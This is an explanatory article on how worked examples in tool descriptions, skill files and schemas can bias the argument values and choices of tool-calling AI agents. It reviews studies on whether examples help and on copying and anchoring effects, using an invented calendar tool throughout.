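# How worked examples in tool documentation bias the actions of AI agents

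## How tool descriptions and their examples reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, usually over several steps. A tool can be any software that runs on request, such as a weather service, a database search or a program that sends email. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which other software executes. The call names the tool and gives a value for each argument (an input such as a date or a city). Most of the model's information about a tool comes from the tool description, which a developer writes for the model.

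Many tool descriptions contain worked examples, such as a sample date, a sample call or, occasionally, a whole sequence of calls. Developers add them to show a format or a typical use. But an example of a format has to contain a particular value, and the agent may copy that value along with the format. Example bias is a change in the agent's actions caused by an incidental feature of an example, one that an equally valid example could lack. Few experiments have measured it directly in tool-calling agents. Much of the relevant evidence comes from work on prompts in general and from older research on how people respond to examples in survey questions and to suggested options.

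### One call, from description to result

Suppose a developer has written the following description for a calendar tool. The tool and its example are invented.

```
create_event
Adds an event to the user's calendar.

Arguments (all required):
  title              text
  start              date and time in ISO format
  duration_minutes   whole number
  visibility         "public" or "private"

Example:
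  create_event(title="Design review",
               start="2026-03-12T09:00",
               duration_minutes=30,
               visibility="public")
```

A user of this calendar types: "Put a call with Dana on Tuesday afternoon."

The application combines the user's request with the tool description in the prompt, the text the model works from. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that it injects tool definitions into the system message, the model's standing instructions, in a syntax it has trained the model on. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the equivalent guide for Claude, includes the template, which consists of a sentence telling the model that it has tools, some formatting rules, the tool definitions, and then the developer's system prompt. The sample call and the user's request therefore reach the model as parts of the same text, with only wording and layout to mark the sample call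 as an illustration.

The model then decides whether to call a tool and which one, and fills in the arguments. Some values come almost directly from the request, while others have to be inferred. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for Apple's third-quarter income. The model has to infer the stock symbol "AAPL" and the statement type "quarterly_income_statement", neither of which the user typed. For the call with Dana, the model might write a title, a start at 14:00 on the coming Tuesday, 30 minutes and "public". The application executes the call and adds the result to the prompt. The model then either answers the user or makes another call, and this loop can repeat as often as the task requires.

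Many applications handle the exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Under MCP, a tool sits on a server, which may belong to another company. The application requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema, which specifies the arguments and their types in machine-readable form. When the model writes a call, the application forwards it to the server. The person who wrote an example may therefore never have met the people who built the agent, and the same example may reach many different models.

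Servers must also validate what they receive. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes a sample error for a flight search with a departure date in the past. The application passes the error message to the model, which can correct the date and try again. A similar check would catch a malformed start time in `create_event`, but it would accept the values 30 and "public" even if the model had copied them from the sample call without a reason, because both are valid.

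### Where the examples sit

The smallest examples follow an "e.g." in the description of a single argument. OpenAI describes the location argument of a weather tool as "City and country e.g. Bogotá, Colombia", and Anthropic describes it as "The city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". Each example shows how to write a location and also puts a specific city into the prompt.

Longer examples, like the sample call for `create_event`, go into the free text of the description. Some of that text was originally written for human readers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a tool system for robots in which one line of code turns an ordinary function into a tool. The function's docstring (a comment that explains the function to other programmers) becomes the tool's description, so any example in it also goes into the prompt. According to the same paper, the definition is the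 model's only source of information about what a tool does before a call. That is probably a little too strong for something as familiar as a calendar, because a model's training data will have included a great many calendar programs.

Anthropic also provides a separate field, `input_examples`, for sample sets of arguments. Its weather tool has three: San Francisco in fahrenheit, Tokyo in celsius, and New York with no unit, to show that the agent may leave the unit out. LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to models from many companies, illustrates the field with a calendar tool in its documentation, *Anthropic Tool Input Examples*. The tool has two sample events on the same day: a "Team Standup" at 09:00 with two attendees and a "Lunch Break" at 12:00 with none. LiteLLM recommends two to five examples per tool, with realistic values rather than obvious dummies such as "test@test.com".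 Following this advice may help an agent see what a normal call looks like, but it also makes the sample values harder to tell from real ones.

MCP tool definitions have no dedicated examples field, but their input schemas follow JSON Schema, a general language for describing data. JSON Schema's *Annotations* lists an `examples` keyword, which holds sample values and doesn't affect validation. Developers can put examples there too, but the model sees them only if the application passes them on.

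It is uncertain how common all this is. Hasan and colleagues had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, and 77.9% fell below the minimum standard for examples. That figure includes tools with sparse or uninformative examples as well as tools with none, and a description with a lone "e.g." might well fail. The three models also agreed less about examples than about any other part of the descriptions.

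Some examples reach the agent only in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills, folders of instructions and scripts that work like a manual. At startup the agent gets only each skill's name and a short description. If a skill looks relevant, the agent opens its main file, SKILL.md, and can then go on to further files. Microsoft suggests that the main file contain step-by-step guidance and "examples of inputs and outputs", among other things.

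*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examined 238 such files from a public marketplace. Only 17.7% had a section of example use cases, but an automated detector judged that just 34% lacked helpful examples, so many examples evidently appear elsewhere in the text. The detector also found that 62% of the files prescribe a rigid series of commands. One spreadsheet skill shows how to insert a row, using commands that include a row number, a sheet called "Budget FY2025", a "Utilities" label and a set of amounts. An agent that follows this example too closely could copy the order of the steps as well as the values.

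These incidental details usually survive copying, so a number the first author happened to type will usually still be in the copy. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,462 software-engineering skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects, and found that 1,841 were nearly identical to the original. Among 188 copies that developers altered on adoption, 15.4% had changes to output specifications or worked examples.

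All the examples so far act through in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numerical values learned in training. Removing the text from the prompt also removes its influence on later tasks. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data, does change the weights. For tool use, the data consist largely of demonstrations that pair a request with the correct call. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes fine-tuning on such datasets as an established way to improve tool calling.

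The number of training examples can be modest. *ParaTool* (2026), which moves knowledge about tools out of the prompt and into the model's weights, collected an average of 75 examples per tool for one benchmark. For another, it used a language model to generate 20 per tool, each with a user query and a valid call, and then combined these into longer sequences. If most of the examples for a calendar tool happened to create 30-minute events, the model could acquire a habit that later edits to the documentation would not remove, and a developer who read the prompt would not find the cause there.

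### Defaults, allowed values and instructions

Besides examples, a tool description can include other elements that give the agent specific values, and these differ in status from examples. Hasan and colleagues reproduce a description of a real tool, `get_historical_stock_prices`, that has nearly all of these elements within a few lines. It gives "AAPL" as an example of a stock symbol. For the `period` argument, it lists the allowed values, from "1d" to "max", and a default, "1mo". It also includes an instruction to use either `period` or a start and an end.

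An enumerated list restricts the agent to the values it contains. A default takes effect when the agent supplies no value. An instruction states what the agent should do, and an agent that ignores it has made a mistake. An example does none of these things, so if a description uses the price of Apple shares as its example, an agent that never asks for that price has still followed the description. In `create_event`, the "public" and "private" in the list of arguments are allowed values, and the "public" in the sample call is an example. The tool has no default for visibility.

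These distinctions are less clear in practice. JSON Schema advises developers not to repeat a default among the examples, because the default "will be treated as another example". A default written into a description is also text in the prompt, so it could influence an agent that fills in the argument instead of omitting it. Some skills also contain templates that the agent ought to reproduce exactly. Gao and colleagues mention one with a ready-made configuration file to be inserted verbatim into a project.

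Hasan and colleagues count examples among the parts of a description that define a tool's functional contract, along with the tool's purpose and the meaning of its parameters. This fits the ISO date in the sample call, which shows the agent how to write a start time, but not the values 30 and "public", which the agent doesn't have to use.

### The swap test

A researcher can test whether an example biases an agent by replacing it with another that teaches the same format, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent's actions change. For `create_event`, the replacement could keep the title and start time but change the duration from 30 minutes to 45 and the visibility from "public" to "private". A model's output can vary from run to run, so the comparison needs many runs with each version. If the agent books more 45-minute calls and more private ones after the swap, the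 example has influenced it.

A single 30-minute booking is weak evidence that the example influenced the agent, because half an hour is an ordinary length for a call and an agent that had never seen the example might well pick it. Swapping the example for a different one would be a better test than deleting it, since deletion also removes the illustration of the date format, which might itself change the agent's behaviour.

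The demonstrations in developer guides, which serve another purpose, also cannot show whether a model takes a value from the user or from the example. In Anthropic's demonstration of `input_examples`, the first sample location is San Francisco, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. OpenAI describes the argument of a horoscope tool as "An astrological sign like Taurus or Aquarius", and its imaginary user is an Aquarius. In both cases, the correct call would look the same whichever source the model used.

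The test depends on judging which features of an example are incidental, and people can disagree about that. Anthropic's weather examples pair an American city with fahrenheit and a Japanese one with celsius. The schema would also allow Tokyo in fahrenheit, so on a strict reading the pairing is incidental. A more natural reading is that the pairing is meant to show the agent to use the local unit, so an agent that follows it has learned what the developer intended. Someone could defend the calendar example in the same way if the company that runs the calendar keeps its meetings short and open to all, but nothing in the description of `create_event` supports that reading. The nine o'clock start is also incidental, but here the user's "afternoon" rules it out.

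### When the request leaves a gap

How much the bias matters depends on what the user has specified. If the user had written "Put a private 45-minute call with Dana on Tuesday at 2 pm", the start time, length and visibility would each have one correct value. An agent that booked 30 minutes and set the visibility to "public" would have made an error that any test comparing tool calls with a correct answer would catch.

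The request about Dana is underspecified, meaning that it leaves at least one argument open to several acceptable values, such as thirty or forty-five minutes. Example bias here shifts the agent from one acceptable choice to another, so a test that scores calls as right or wrong won't detect even a large shift. The choices can still have different consequences. "Public" and "private" both fit the request, but a public entry may let colleagues see that the call is taking place.

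An agent may be able to look up a missing value instead of choosing one itself. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes agents that act by writing small programs, gives an example in which a user asks for a reminder to Alice about a team meeting but doesn't mention a time. The agent searches its stored notes, where it had earlier recorded "Friday 3pm". An agent may also be able to ask for the value. MCP now lets a server answer a call with a request for more input, which the application can show to the user as a form. If an argument is optional, the agent can leave it out and let the tool's default apply.

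An agent cannot always leave an argument out. In the strict mode that OpenAI recommends, which guarantees that calls match the schema, developers must mark every argument as required, although they can let the model enter null for optional ones. Some models also tend to fill in missing values unasked. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Define tools* cautioned that the company's smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". With `create_event`, every argument is required and null is not allowed, so an agent that neither asks nor finds an answer elsewhere has to choose a length and a visibility. An example seems likely to have the most influence here, when the only duration in the prompt is the 30 in the sample call, though none of the evidence above measures this.

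## What examples contribute to correct tool use

Developers add examples to tool descriptions because they expect agents to make better calls with them. How much bias is worth accepting depends on the size of that benefit. A slight pull towards a sample call's values may be acceptable if the call prevents many failures, but a developer can delete a sample that prevents none. The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the popularity of examples suggests. In the most direct experiment, agents did about equally well without examples.

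### What a schema leaves out

Anthropic announced its `input_examples` field in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025; hereafter *advanced tool use*). The company argued that an input schema defines which calls are structurally valid but can't show when to include an optional argument, which combinations of arguments make sense, or what conventions the software behind the tool expects.

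*Advanced tool use* gives the example of `create_ticket`, a tool for filing software faults and requests, with three sample tickets. The most detailed ticket reports a login page that returns an error. It has critical priority, a due date of 2024-11-06, and a reporter with the ID USR-12345, an email address and a phone number. It also has an escalation entry with level 2, a notice to the manager and a four-hour deadline. The ticket requesting a dark mode has a reporter but no contact details, due date or escalation, and the ticket about updating documentation has only a title. An agent can learn from these samples how to format dates and user IDs, and that escalation is for urgent faults, not feature requests.

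JSON Schema can express more of the rules for correct tool use than Anthropic's argument suggests. A developer can use it to specify a date format or a pattern for IDs, and to require one argument whenever another is present. But it has no keyword for conventions, such as whether a broken login page gets escalation level 2 or level 3.

The sample tickets also leave some conventions unclear. The only critical ticket has a four-hour deadline, which could be company policy or a number someone typed just to fill the field.

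Anthropic reports that in internal testing, examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. An improvement that large would justify tolerating considerable bias. However, Anthropic was testing its own feature, and the figure is for the complex arguments the feature was designed to handle, so it may not apply to a tool with two simple arguments.

A missing convention can also lead to poor tool use without causing an error. Hasan and colleagues describe a scenario with the stock-price tool `get_historical_stock_prices`. The tool's description says to use either `period` or a start and an end, but doesn't give the exact names or format of the date arguments. When users ask what happened around last March, the agent falls back on `period` and fetches several years of prices. Every call is valid, but the answers are slow and expensive. In another version of the server, the description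 names `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd. It includes no sample date, but the agent still requests only the dates it needs.

*97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026), a blog post on a site that sells MCP testing, gives a similar case with identifiers. An agent that has to guess the format of an issue key sends "1234" to a server that requires "PROJ-1234". Tiwari's remedy is one line that gives the form PROJ-123 and adds that another tool, `list_issues`, returns valid keys. The sample key shows the agent only the format, and the mention of `list_issues` shows it where to find a real key.

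### Manuals and demonstrations

In early work on tool use, researchers mostly taught language models with demonstrations. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether a manual would work as well. They renamed 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line tools so that models could not rely on what they remembered from training. They tested models on 50 questions, each requiring at least two commands. The manuals for all 200 commands would not fit into one prompt, so they used a keyword search to select the most relevant ones and cut those to length.

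The answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's commands that were correct with the share of the correct commands that the model produced.

| Material in the prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Documentation only | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.35 on average |

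The demonstrations helped little on their own because a few examples cannot cover 200 commands. In one task, the model had seen demonstrations of copying data but not of the less common `--port` flag. It instead wrote `-P`, the port flag in the familiar Linux command `scp`. With the documentation in the prompt, the model found the correct flag.

Adding demonstrations to the documentation did not improve scores. Hsieh and colleagues note that scores were consistently lower with both than with documentation alone, but a gap of 0.01 to 0.03 on 50 questions is too small to show that the demonstrations did harm. Documentation also made demonstrations largely unnecessary on three existing benchmarks, which had between 7 and 20 tools each. With documentation and no demonstrations, gpt-3.5-turbo did as well on maths questions about tables as with 16 demonstrations, and better on science questions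 than with 10.

Hsieh and colleagues also gave an early warning that demonstrations can lead to "undesirable biased usage" if a developer picks the wrong one. Their evidence is that scores varied widely with the choice of demonstrations when the prompt contained only a few. This shows that the choice affects accuracy, but they did not measure whether the model became more likely to use the particular tools or values in the demonstrations.

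Both models are now very old. The documentation condition also probably included examples, since the researchers used Google's manuals without editing them for quality, and Google's reference pages usually include sample commands. The experiment therefore compares a manual with a set of solved tasks, and does not show whether the manual would have worked as well without its own samples.

### Examples written by a model

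Many tools lack a manual as thorough as Google's, so Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *EASYTOOL*, had ChatGPT write what was missing. ChatGPT first condensed a tool's documentation into a short description of its functions, then invented a scenario with sample values for each function. In the scenario for an eBay tool, a user wants the details of product 1954 in Germany. The researchers ran the tools with the sample values to check that the calls worked. Three annotators also examined 100 scenarios and judged them all reasonable.

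On ToolBench, a collection of requests that require several public web services, the new descriptions averaged 748 tokens (word fragments), down from 2,530. With them, ChatGPT's success rate on two difficult subsets rose from 15.0% to 52.8%, and GPT-4's rose from 46.0% to 70.0%. The generated descriptions also worked better than ordinary demonstrations on a set of arithmetic problems. ChatGPT solved 91.7% of the single-step problems with the descriptions and 85.0% with four worked examples in the prompt.

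EASYTOOL combined two changes, concise descriptions and new examples, and its main experiments do not separate their effects. Much of the gain on ToolBench could come from cutting irrelevant text. The checks on the examples showed only that their values were valid. A call with product 1954 in Germany can succeed, but an agent that sees this example could still choose Germany too often when a user doesn't mention a country.

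### What happened when researchers removed the examples

Hasan and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of examples. They divided a good tool description into six components: purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, parameter explanations, adequate length, and examples. They then rewrote the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks and 202 tools, and compared agents' performance with different components in the prompt.

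GPT-4.1-mini did most of the rewriting, but the researchers took the examples from real tool runs, because a model that has never run a tool may invent calls that fail. They wrote small tasks for each tool, ran them through Anthropic's desktop application and recorded the calls and results. Each tool needed at least one task that succeeded and at least one that produced an error or an empty result. For the stock-price tool, a request for Salesforce prices from 1 November to 2 December 2020 succeeded, but a request for 2 December alone returned nothing because the tool requires a range longer than zero days.

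The rewritten descriptions raised the success rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models. They also increased the number of steps by a median of 67.46%, and the success rate fell in 16.67% of the combinations of model and domain.

Little of this gain can be credited to the examples. To save space, the researchers left out the examples and parameter explanations for the smallest model, Qwen3-Next. Its success rate still rose by 5.6 points, and it was the only one of the four models to need fewer steps than before. The researchers' significance test for the gain in success also relied on Qwen3-Next, the only model for which they had run each task with both the old and new descriptions.

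The direct test of examples was an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. It covered five pairs of model and domain. The full rewrite had raised the success rate in three pairs and lowered it in two. The table gives the success rates from the first version of the paper, dated February 2026, and task counts calculated from the percentages.

| Domain and model | Tasks | All components | Without examples | Purpose and examples only |
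|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 40 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Location navigation, GPT-4.1 | 45 | 31.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Repository management, Qwen3-Coder | 33 | 18.2% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | 19 | 21.1% | 21.1% | 26.3% |
| Web searching, GLM-4.5 | 55 | 18.2% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

No combination of components was best in every domain. In finance, a description with only purpose and guidelines scored 67.5%, higher than any version in the table. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to precise instructions in the guidelines, such as to set the end date one day later than expected because the tool returns the previous day's closing price.

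To test the role of examples, the researchers compared the full description, the description without examples and the best-performing reduced description for each pair. They used Cochran's Q, a statistical test for pass-or-fail results on the same tasks under three or more conditions. The p-value was above 0.20 every time, meaning that if the three descriptions worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a fifth of the time. The researchers conclude that removing examples does not significantly reduce performance, contrary to the traditional view that examples in a prompt help. Tiwari, who wrote after a revision of the paper on 31 May 2026, gives the same main figures for the full rewrite.

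### How far the null result goes

A non-significant difference in samples this small does not rule out a useful benefit. In 3D design, a single task accounts for more than five percentage points. Across all five pairs, agents completed 57 of 192 tasks with the full descriptions and 52 without the examples, a difference of 2.6 points in the examples' favour. As a rough estimate, if removing the examples changed about as many outcomes as the 26 changed by switching to the best reduced description, the 95% confidence interval for the examples' contribution would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the gain from the entire rewrite.

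The direction of the change also differed between domains. Without examples, agents completed one fewer task in finance, two fewer in location navigation and three fewer in web searching, but one more in repository management and the same number in 3D design. These differences could be noise around a small benefit from examples, or examples could help agents use some tools and hinder them with others.

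The ablation is also harder to interpret because the examples had already influenced the rest of the text. GPT-4.1-mini received records of real calls when it wrote the final descriptions, and the researchers had collected some of those calls specifically to uncover the tools' limitations. A lesson from a failed call could enter the limitations or guidelines and stay in the prompt after the example was removed. So the ablation tests whether examples add anything to a thorough description that already draws on them.

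Most real tool descriptions are far from thorough. Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in 97.1% of them, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. The full description of PayPal's official invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A sample invoice might well help, but the study did not test the original descriptions with examples added.

Examples could change an agent's behaviour even if its success rate stayed exactly the same. The paper's counts imply that GPT-4.1 completed nine of the location tasks both with and without examples, five only with examples and three only without. It therefore completed just two more tasks with examples, but the outcome differed on eight, although some of those differences are probably ordinary variation between runs.

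Success rates also don't change when examples shift an agent from one acceptable choice to another. The experiment therefore measures a possible benefit of examples, but provides almost no evidence about whether agents copy values from them or prefer tools that have them.

### What vendors advise

Anthropic's advice on examples has shifted. In an earlier guide, *Choosing a model*, the company recommended that developers "Prioritize descriptions over examples". In the current *Define tools*, it still puts descriptions first but suggests `input_examples` for tools with complex inputs, nested data or format-sensitive arguments. A simple example uses about 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one 100 to 200, which is little for one tool but adds up for an agent with hundreds. Every example in this field must also be valid under the tool's schema, so a developer who wants to warn against a malformed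 call has to describe the mistake in words.

In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to include examples and edge cases, especially to correct recurring failures, but adds in brackets, "Adding examples may hurt performance for reasoning models." OpenAI gives no evidence for this and doesn't explain how developers should reconcile it with the advice. The question matters more now because companies mostly use reasoning models, which work through a problem at some length before answering, for demanding agent work.

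Recent research offers some support for the note, though on reasoning problems and not on tool calls. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did no better with eight solved problems in the prompt than with none, and sometimes did worse. The solved problems mainly helped the model put its answer in the expected format. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that reasoning models perform significantly worse when given solved problems from a dataset. The suggested explanation is that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to their style and fit them into its own work, and a strong reasoner gains little from the guidance.

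Examples can also reduce the accuracy of models that aren't reasoning models. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on absurd versions of everyday situations, found that nearly all models were less accurate with examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the rules of the test. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set of rules.

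By contrast, examples mostly help with text classification. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1% to 3% in most cases, and by nearly 4% on detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but lost about 4% on one test of sorting questions by type.

A plausible reason for the difference is that classification depends on conventions. Whoever labels the data partly decides what counts as sarcasm, and a few labelled cases show a model where that person drew the line. A maths problem has no such hidden convention. A tool call may require an agent both to work out a sequence of steps, for which a strong model probably needs little help from examples, and to write a date or an ID in a form it cannot deduce. If this is right, examples should help most with arguments that have unusual conventions, whichever type of model reads them. Examples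 may also distract a model less in tool documentation than in the reasoning studies, because a tool's sample arguments are usually a few short values with no reasoning attached, whereas the studies used solved problems. This would need to be tested on tool calls.

The developer of a public MCP server would struggle to tailor examples to different models. According to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, such a server has no information about which model is using it and presents the same tools to all of them, although models respond differently to common prompting patterns. The application could select the examples instead. For their experiments, Hasan and colleagues built a router that assembles each description from selected components before the model receives it. With a similar router, the company that runs an agent could keep the examples for a small model that needs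 them and omit them for a stronger one, without changing the server.

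## Copying and anchoring of argument values

An agent may take argument values from examples even if the examples don't change how many tasks it completes. If the user doesn't specify the length or visibility of the call with Dana, the agent could fill in `create_event` by copying the example's values exactly, favouring a value because it appears often or late in the prompt, or choosing a number closer to the example's than it otherwise would have.

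A swap test would measure this directly. We found no such experiment on argument values, though one may exist. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to add sample calls such as `calculate_sum(a = 5, b = 10)` to tool descriptions, but it studied which tool an agent chooses, not the values it then enters. The evidence on values comes mostly from simpler prompts without tools, and from one study of how an agent's memories of its user change its tool calls.

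### Exact copying

A language model writes one token at a time, using components called attention heads to bring in information from earlier text. Some of these, called induction heads, continue text that has begun to repeat. If the current token has appeared before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this operation may account for much of what models learn from their prompts.

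Suppose the agent has just written `duration_minutes=` in its call for Dana. The same characters occur in the sample call, followed by 30, so an induction head would make 30 more likely. It would also make "public" more likely, because the word `visibility` comes shortly before it both in the sample call and in the list of arguments, which names "public" before "private". "Design review" would similarly become more likely as a title, but the request contains more specific wording the agent could use instead.

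The agent also needs to copy Dana's name from the request, the exact argument names, and the layout of the sample date. A model that copied less overall would probably make more invalid calls.

Copying can also affect whether the agent fills in an argument at all. Suppose the developer adds an optional argument, `reminder_minutes`, and extends the sample call to end with `visibility="public", reminder_minutes=10`. After writing the visibility for Dana's call, the agent might then copy what comes next in the sample and add a reminder that nobody asked for. If the sample had no reminder, a closing bracket would come next instead. Anthropic's New York weather example makes good use of the same tendency by omitting the unit.

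This account of `create_event` is an inference from how models handle repeated text, since nobody seems to have traced a copied tool argument to an induction head. But researchers have measured copying from examples in simpler tasks. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) showed small, now outdated models a few words with their vowel counts and asked for the count of another word. In the prompt "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", the correct answer is 3. Ali and colleagues would count 2 or 1 as a copying error, which they define as a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the examples.

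Ali and colleagues then looked at three other tasks: lowercasing letters, forming plurals and turning verbs into their "-ing" form. Copying errors made up most of the mistakes made by the three models they checked, GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B. The researchers report that smaller models are especially prone to such errors.

To find the cause, the researchers collected vowel-counting prompts that had led to copying errors. For each prompt, they compared the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of the answers in the examples. They used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference. This method raises a neuron's weight from zero to its real value in small steps and adds up the effects. They then removed the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in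 different layers and kept the setting that worked best on further vowel-counting questions.

The pruned models also did better on tasks unrelated to vowels. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after pruning when the task was to capitalise a letter.

| Examples in the prompt | OPT-350M | GPT-2 Small | Bloom-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% → 51% | 24% → 53% | 76% → 81% |
| 2 | 72% → 87% | 96% → 96% | 92% → 96% |
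| 3 | 85% → 94% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 98% |
| 4 | 92% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 98% |

Removing the same share of neurons at random had a much smaller effect. With one example, it left the scores of OPT-350M and Bloom-560M about the same and raised GPT-2 Small's only to 34%. So, at least in these models, a fairly small group of neurons seems to bias them toward copying rather than working out the rule.

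The steep rise between one example and two probably occurs because a single example can fit more than one rule. The pair "a → A" fits both "capitalise the letter" and "answer A", and it takes a second example to rule out "answer A". A single sample call is ambiguous in the same way, because nothing in it marks the 30 as a number to replace.

The definition of a copying error leaves out copied values that happen to be acceptable, such as 30 minutes for the call with Dana. It also counts coincidental matches, which must be fairly common in vowel counting, where only a few answers are plausible. The researchers also didn't test tool calls, in which an agent without its copying neurons might get argument names wrong.

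### Frequent and recent values

When a prompt contains several examples, their values have competing effects on the model's output. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) lists three biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Models tend to produce the answer that most of the examples have (majority label bias), answers near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words common in their training data (common token bias).

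With a single sample call, each value is both the most frequent and the most recent. Suppose the developer of `create_event` adds two more samples, so that the three lengths are 30, 30 and 60 minutes, in that order. Frequency then favours 30 and recency favours 60, but neither is evidence of how long a call with Dana should be. Adding samples helps only if their values vary, and even then their order may matter.

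An agent's prompt also contains its own earlier calls. If a user asks for five events in one session and the agent copies 30 from the sample for the first, then 30 appears twice in the prompt by the time it books the second event and three times by the third. The agent could therefore keep repeating one copied value for the rest of the session. In Anthropic's template, tool definitions come before the developer's instructions and the conversation, so recency probably reduces the influence of samples in an ordinary tool description. A skill file that the agent opens halfway through a task comes later in the prompt, so its sample values may have more influence.

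Common token bias may already lead an agent to choose an ordinary length such as 30 minutes, so copying would be easier to recognise if the sample used an unusual length, such as 25 minutes.

Schoch and Ji's own experiment shows that models can also pick up a pattern that no single example contains. They used seven datasets in which a model sorts texts into two classes, for example by whether two sentences mean the same thing. From each dataset they chose 16 demonstrations, taking the shortest texts of one class and the longest of the other. Length was irrelevant to the task, but a model could have inferred from the demonstrations alone that it mattered.

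Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters learned, to some extent, the false rule that a text's length indicates its class. They became less accurate on texts whose length didn't match the demonstrations for their class. The effect generally began at around eight demonstrations and typically grew with more. On one dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to produce it. The effect showed no consistent trend with size in a family of models ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

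A tool description with two or three samples may be too short for this kind of learning, but a long skill file or a session with many earlier calls could contain enough examples. If the sample events with long titles all happened to be private and the rest public, an agent might start choosing visibility by title length. Changing one value in one sample would be unlikely to reveal this, because the pattern spans the whole set.

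### Shifts towards a number

An example value can also influence the number an agent chooses when the agent doesn't copy it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 before they estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their median estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

Suppose a user of `create_event` asks for a planning workshop without giving a length. An agent might choose 120 minutes without a sample, but 90 after seeing the sample's 30-minute event. Because 90 is not in the prompt, a search for copied values would not detect the influence. The sample's nine o'clock start might similarly move Dana's call from 15:00 to 13:00, which is still Tuesday afternoon.

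Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models in two ways. In one, they asked a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, then asked for the quantity itself. In the other, they put an unrelated sentence before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." They asked each question up to 100 times per condition and counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was both statistically significant and fairly large.

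Across both tests, between 22% and 61% of questions met this standard, depending on the model. The higher-or-lower comparison affected most of the more capable models more than the slot machine did. GPT-4o was anchored on 36.7% of the comparison questions and 12.8% of the slot machine questions. A sample call seems to fall between these two set-ups. Its 30 is a value for the same argument the agent has to fill in, so it is more relevant than a slot machine's number, but nobody asks the agent to compare Dana's call with it.

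Other experiments find effects in the same direction, with large differences between models. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers, and found mostly positive effects. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested six vision-language models on 700 images, each with an embedded number from 0 to 10. The number explained 18% to 77% of the variation in the models' scores. With one wording, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B copied the number 8, so partial shifts and outright copying can occur in the same experiment.

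Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the anchoring effect inside four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers. The anchor number again appeared in a sentence about a slot machine, and the control prompts replaced it with a string of Xs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted the most. Its average estimate moved down by 14% of the range of options after a low number and up by 20% after a high one, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved by only 6% and 2%.

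The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that were responsible for the effect. Connections between components accounted for it much better than individual components did, and the effect depended on largely the same connections for low and high numbers. Anchoring therefore seems to come more from the model's ordinary routes from prompt to answer than from a few faulty parts. The kind of pruning that reduced copying might not work as well here, though Owusu and colleagues did not try it.

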